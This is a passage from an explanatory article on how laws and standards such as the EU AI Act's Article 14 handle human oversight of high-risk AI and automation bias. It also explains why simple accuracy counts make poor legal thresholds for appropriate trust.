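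A patient, a doctor and an insurer may still disagree about how many unnecessary scans are worth one early diagnosis. If researchers state their ratio in advance, readers who disagree with it can recalculate the result with their own.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making appropriate trust a legal requirement. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, which the Act describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign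 oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

Article 14 doesn't state how many errors an overseer has to catch. The only number it gives is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where at least two people must as a rule confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each missed 40% of false matches independently, both would miss only 16%, but when one person misses a false match, the other probably will too.

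These duties are not yet binding. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* says they will take effect in late 2027 and predicts that, until then, only contracts, if anything, will determine whether human oversight of a system is real.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains why a numerical threshold would be hard to set. Nobody has an objective measure of "safe enough", and the effectiveness of oversight depends on the technology, the person and the setting. The paper also contrasts Article 14 with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A person who approves every output might seem to satisfy the wording of the data protection rule but provides no meaningful oversight.

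A simple count of right decisions is therefore a poor legal standard. In the example with 90 correct predictions, the person who approves everything makes more right decisions than the user who catches six errors. A better legal threshold would set the share of harmful errors that overseers must catch and limit how many correct outputs they may reject.

Choosing the wrong statistic could also mislead a regulator. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from MRI scans, and attributes 45.5% of the errors they made with AI to automation bias. This percentage doesn't measure how often clinicians followed wrong advice. The user in the example makes 13 mistakes, of which 4 (31%) come from following the model. If the user stopped rejecting correct predictions, only those 4 mistakes would remain, and the share that came from following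 the model would rise to 100%.

In practice, developers may have to show compliance through documents instead of scores. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for developers of hiring systems, including which explanations overseers receive, how they learn to interpret them, whether they know about the risks of automation bias, and whether more than one person oversees each case. A company could answer all of these questions in detail without testing whether its recruiters notice when the system wrongly rejects a good applicant.

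In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published ten non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices. In one, the regulators ask developers to focus on how well the person and the AI perform together, but they set no minimum. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how organisations manage their AI systems and doesn't set a score that the people who use them must reach.

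Recent proposals include new measures of appropriate trust but no score that would count as enough. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors in an AI's answers and plotting how often people rely on the answers against how often the answers are correct. Karraz and Shahin's measures include the rate at which clinicians accept advice known to be wrong, and they want manufacturers to publish the share of cases their systems miss in each patient group. They acknowledge that several of their measures still lack validated instruments. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have not agreed on which measures to use, so a regulator that wanted to set a threshold now would first have to choose among them.
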